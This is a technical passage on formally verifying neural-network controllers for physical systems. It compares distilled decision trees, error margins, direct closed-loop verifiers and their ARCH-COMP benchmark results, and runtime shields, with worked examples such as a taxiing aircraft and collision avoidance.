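The engineer has to recompute the gap for each new network. Without a tree, they would instead repeat the check on I, which also covers a single step. The gap calculation uses only the network, so the tree saves only the part that involves the dynamics. That may be worthwhile if the model of the system takes a lot of computation to analyse, or if the verifier can't process it at all.

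The objection mostly succeeds. A tree helps find an invariant set, and its margin helps when the dynamics are the hard part. Otherwise, an engineer who wants to deploy the network should try the direct check first.

### Local replacements inside direct verifiers

Direct verifiers also replace the network with something simpler and account for the difference. The taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues does this openly:

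1. For one cell of states, simulate some runs over a short time step and draw a region around them, with some room to spare.
2. Fit a linear function of the state to the network's outputs in that region.
3. Take the largest differences above and below the linear function as an error interval.
4. Compute where the system can go if the action is the linear function plus any error in the interval.
5. If the result leaves the region at any point during the step, enlarge the region and repeat.

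The linear function corresponds to the function at a tree's leaf, and the error interval corresponds to the action gap. Step 5 is necessary for the same reason that the gap must hold on all of I.

Step 3 is the weak point because the differences come from sampled states. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove the intervals with the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum. In about 80% of the cells, the tools neither proved the interval nor found a violation, even with a 12-hour time limit for α,β-CROWN. A few of the remaining cells had counterexamples about 5% outside the interval. Widening the intervals by 10% lowered the share of verified cells only from 84% to 83%, but most intervals still lack a proof, so this result is closer to a margin with a sampled gap than to a complete verification.

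They suspect that the form of the query is the problem, because the tools are designed for fixed limits on the output and here the limits depend on the input. A tree with constant leaves avoids this difficulty because its queries have fixed limits. The network's size may also have contributed, since it had seven layers and included a generator of camera images. The interface that Li and colleagues describe accepts expressions that mix inputs and outputs, but that doesn't show that these queries would now finish.

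Other tools prove that the replacement is valid as they construct it. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, encloses the network between linear functions of the state. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses sets described by polynomials. CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), treats nonlinear dynamics in the same way as the network. It takes a line with any slope and shifts it down until it lies below a known lower bound at every point of a grid, then does the reverse for the upper bound. It combines all the steps of the closed loop into one large calculation and splits either a neuron or a range of states where the bounds are too loose.

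These replacements can be much tighter than a tree. On the leaf box from 0.6 to 1 in the running example, the five-leaf tree outputs -1.2 and the network's action is up to 0.48 higher, which gives next states from -0.3 to 0.78. The line -1.2x matches the network exactly and gives 0.18 to 0.3. The verifier also picks each replacement for one network and one region and discards it afterwards, so the replacement never has to work as a controller, whereas a distilled tree has to be safe by itself, with a margin to spare.

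### What closed-loop tools can handle

Every year, developers of closed-loop verifiers run their tools on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of these results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 50 | All four tools, 0.1 to 3 s |
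| Car that steers to a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | Three tools, 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | CORA, 33 s; CROWN-Reach, 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | CROWN-Reach, 135 s; CORA, 412 s |
| The same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | All four tools, 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | None |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Not given | 500 | CORA, for a smaller starting set, 227 s |

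No network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same claims, though one tool became several times faster on some problems.

The docking spacecraft appears stable in simulation, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance. Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the claim with the range of initial speeds halved. For the cart and pole, Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the short control period, 0.02 seconds, causes the difficulty. CORA's proof for that system covers 40% of the starting range in each variable, or about 2.6% of the volume.

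Even so, that proof covers 500 steps, while VESPA could not prove any cart-pole tree safe for 200. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in their starting states and actions, but it is a reason to doubt that a tree is always easier to verify over many steps. A network that steadily brings the state back shrinks the reachable set, while a tree with constant leaves can't shrink it within a leaf box if the system is unstable.

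A safety claim also depends on the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a pendulum stays within its limits when the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model it found a run that breaks the limits.

How a network was trained can affect verification time more than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's network after ordinary training, and 2.3 seconds after training on sets of states instead of single states. *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to distillation. It combines several controllers and distils the mixture into one network, using a training method that keeps the network's slopes small, because networks with small slopes usually take less time to verify. Only the distilled network is deployed, so no proof about the original controllers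 is necessary, just as with a verified tree.

Akinwande and colleagues write that current solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems, though they report significant improvements with CLIPPER. Marzari and colleagues see scalability as the main bottleneck for closed-loop claims.

### The options side by side

The sizes in the table come from published examples, and several of these use a predictive controller or a small network instead of the tree.

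| Option | What runs | What must be proved | What the guarantee covers | Typical system sizes | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the tree | Tree | The tree's closed loop is safe | The tree, from every verified start | Up to 6 state variables; up to about 180 nodes | No small tree performs well, or the tree's proof doesn't finish |
| Margin with a proved gap | Network | The tree tolerates errors up to ε; the gap is at most ε on all of I | The network, from every start in I | 2 to 8 state variables; about 40 to 100 hidden neurons | The gap exceeds the margin, or the solver runs out of time |
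| Margin with a sampled gap | Network | The copy is safe with the estimated gap added | A random start from the sampled distribution, with a stated probability | 2 to 4 state variables; images of 64 × 64 pixels | New conditions, retraining, or rare starts outside the sample |
| Same-decision equivalence | Network | The tree is safe; both controllers choose the same action on all of I | Every property of the tree's runs from I | 4 state variables and 5 layers of 25 neurons, with lists of actions | The network's decision boundaries don't follow the tree's thresholds |
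| Direct verification | Network | The network's closed loop is safe | The network, for the stated time or for all time | Up to 12 state variables or 500 control steps; at most 1,000 neurons | Errors accumulate over many steps, or nobody finds an invariant set |
| Simulation only | Network | Nothing | A failure probability for random starts, at most about 3/n after n runs without a failure (95% confidence) | Anything with a simulator | Failures too rare for the number of runs |

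Simulation should come first, whatever the engineer does next. In the competition, no tool took more than seven seconds to refute a claim, and on most benchmarks CORA simulates random runs before attempting a proof.

If a small tree performs well enough, the simplest choice is to deploy it. If it doesn't, and the network reads state variables, the engineer can try the direct check on an invariant set, including any set found with a tree. The margin test is worth trying when the direct check fails to finish or the verifier can't handle the dynamics. For discrete actions, listing the possible actions in each box usually works better than requiring exact agreement. If the network reads images, only the two options based on samples can cover the real camera.

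### A small continuous controller

For a network with two layers of 64 neurons that steers a robot past an obstacle, the competition results suggest trying a direct verifier first. If verification takes too long, training the network for robustness may help more than distilling it.

Some trees can't meet the cart-pole benchmark's requirement that the pole's angular velocity stay within 0.001 of zero after eight seconds. A tree that can only push with full acceleration to the left or right changes that velocity by about 0.12 in one control period, so it can't meet the requirement at any size. A tree with linear functions at its leaves could, but its thresholds would still complicate the proof.

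### A controller that reads images

The taxiing aircraft steers by a camera on its wing. The network uses the image to estimate the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a fixed formula turns them into a steering angle, -0.74p - 0.44θ. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues verified this loop using a second network that generates 8 × 16 pixel images from the state. Their result therefore concerns generated images, and its intervals are also unproved.

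Distillation is unnecessary here, because the steering formula applied to the true p and θ is already a simple controller that engineers can verify with a margin. The action gap is then the steering error caused by the network's errors in estimating p and θ. If the estimates are off by at most half a metre and one degree, the steering angle is off by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.81 degrees. For the real camera, those error bounds have to come from samples, so the claim should state the runways, weather and light sampled. It has the same limitations as a claim based on any other sampled gap.

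### A discrete controller that no tree can match

Aircraft collision avoidance is an example, because Julian and colleagues found that networks did better than decision trees. Tools that verify the network directly can check a single encounter quickly. In the competition's version, the other aircraft's relative altitude starts within a range of four feet, and the proofs for ten seconds of flight took less than 0.4 seconds. CROWN-Reach proves at each step that the network gives only one instruction for the whole set of states. A wider set would cross decision boundaries, so the tool would have to follow several instructions. For the full range of encounters, the engineer can list the possible instructions in each cell of the state space, as Katz and colleagues did.

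If that fails as well, the tree can act as a guard. This requires a tree with a verified robust invariant set I:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The controller uses the model to compute every next state that the action could lead to under the permitted disturbances.
3. If they all lie in I, the system takes the network's action.
4. Otherwise it takes the tree's action, which keeps the state in I.

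The guard keeps the state in I without requiring any proof about the network. In the running example, the spike network proposes 0.5 at x = 0.9, which would move the state to 1.85. The guard rejects this and uses the five-leaf tree's action of -1.2, which moves the state to 0.15. The network stays in control at every state outside the spike. Because the tree acts only when the network's proposal is unsafe, it doesn't need to perform well.

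Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated these guards, called shields, mainly in small discrete problems. The model also has to run inside the controller at every step, and if the model is wrong, the guard can accept an unsafe action.
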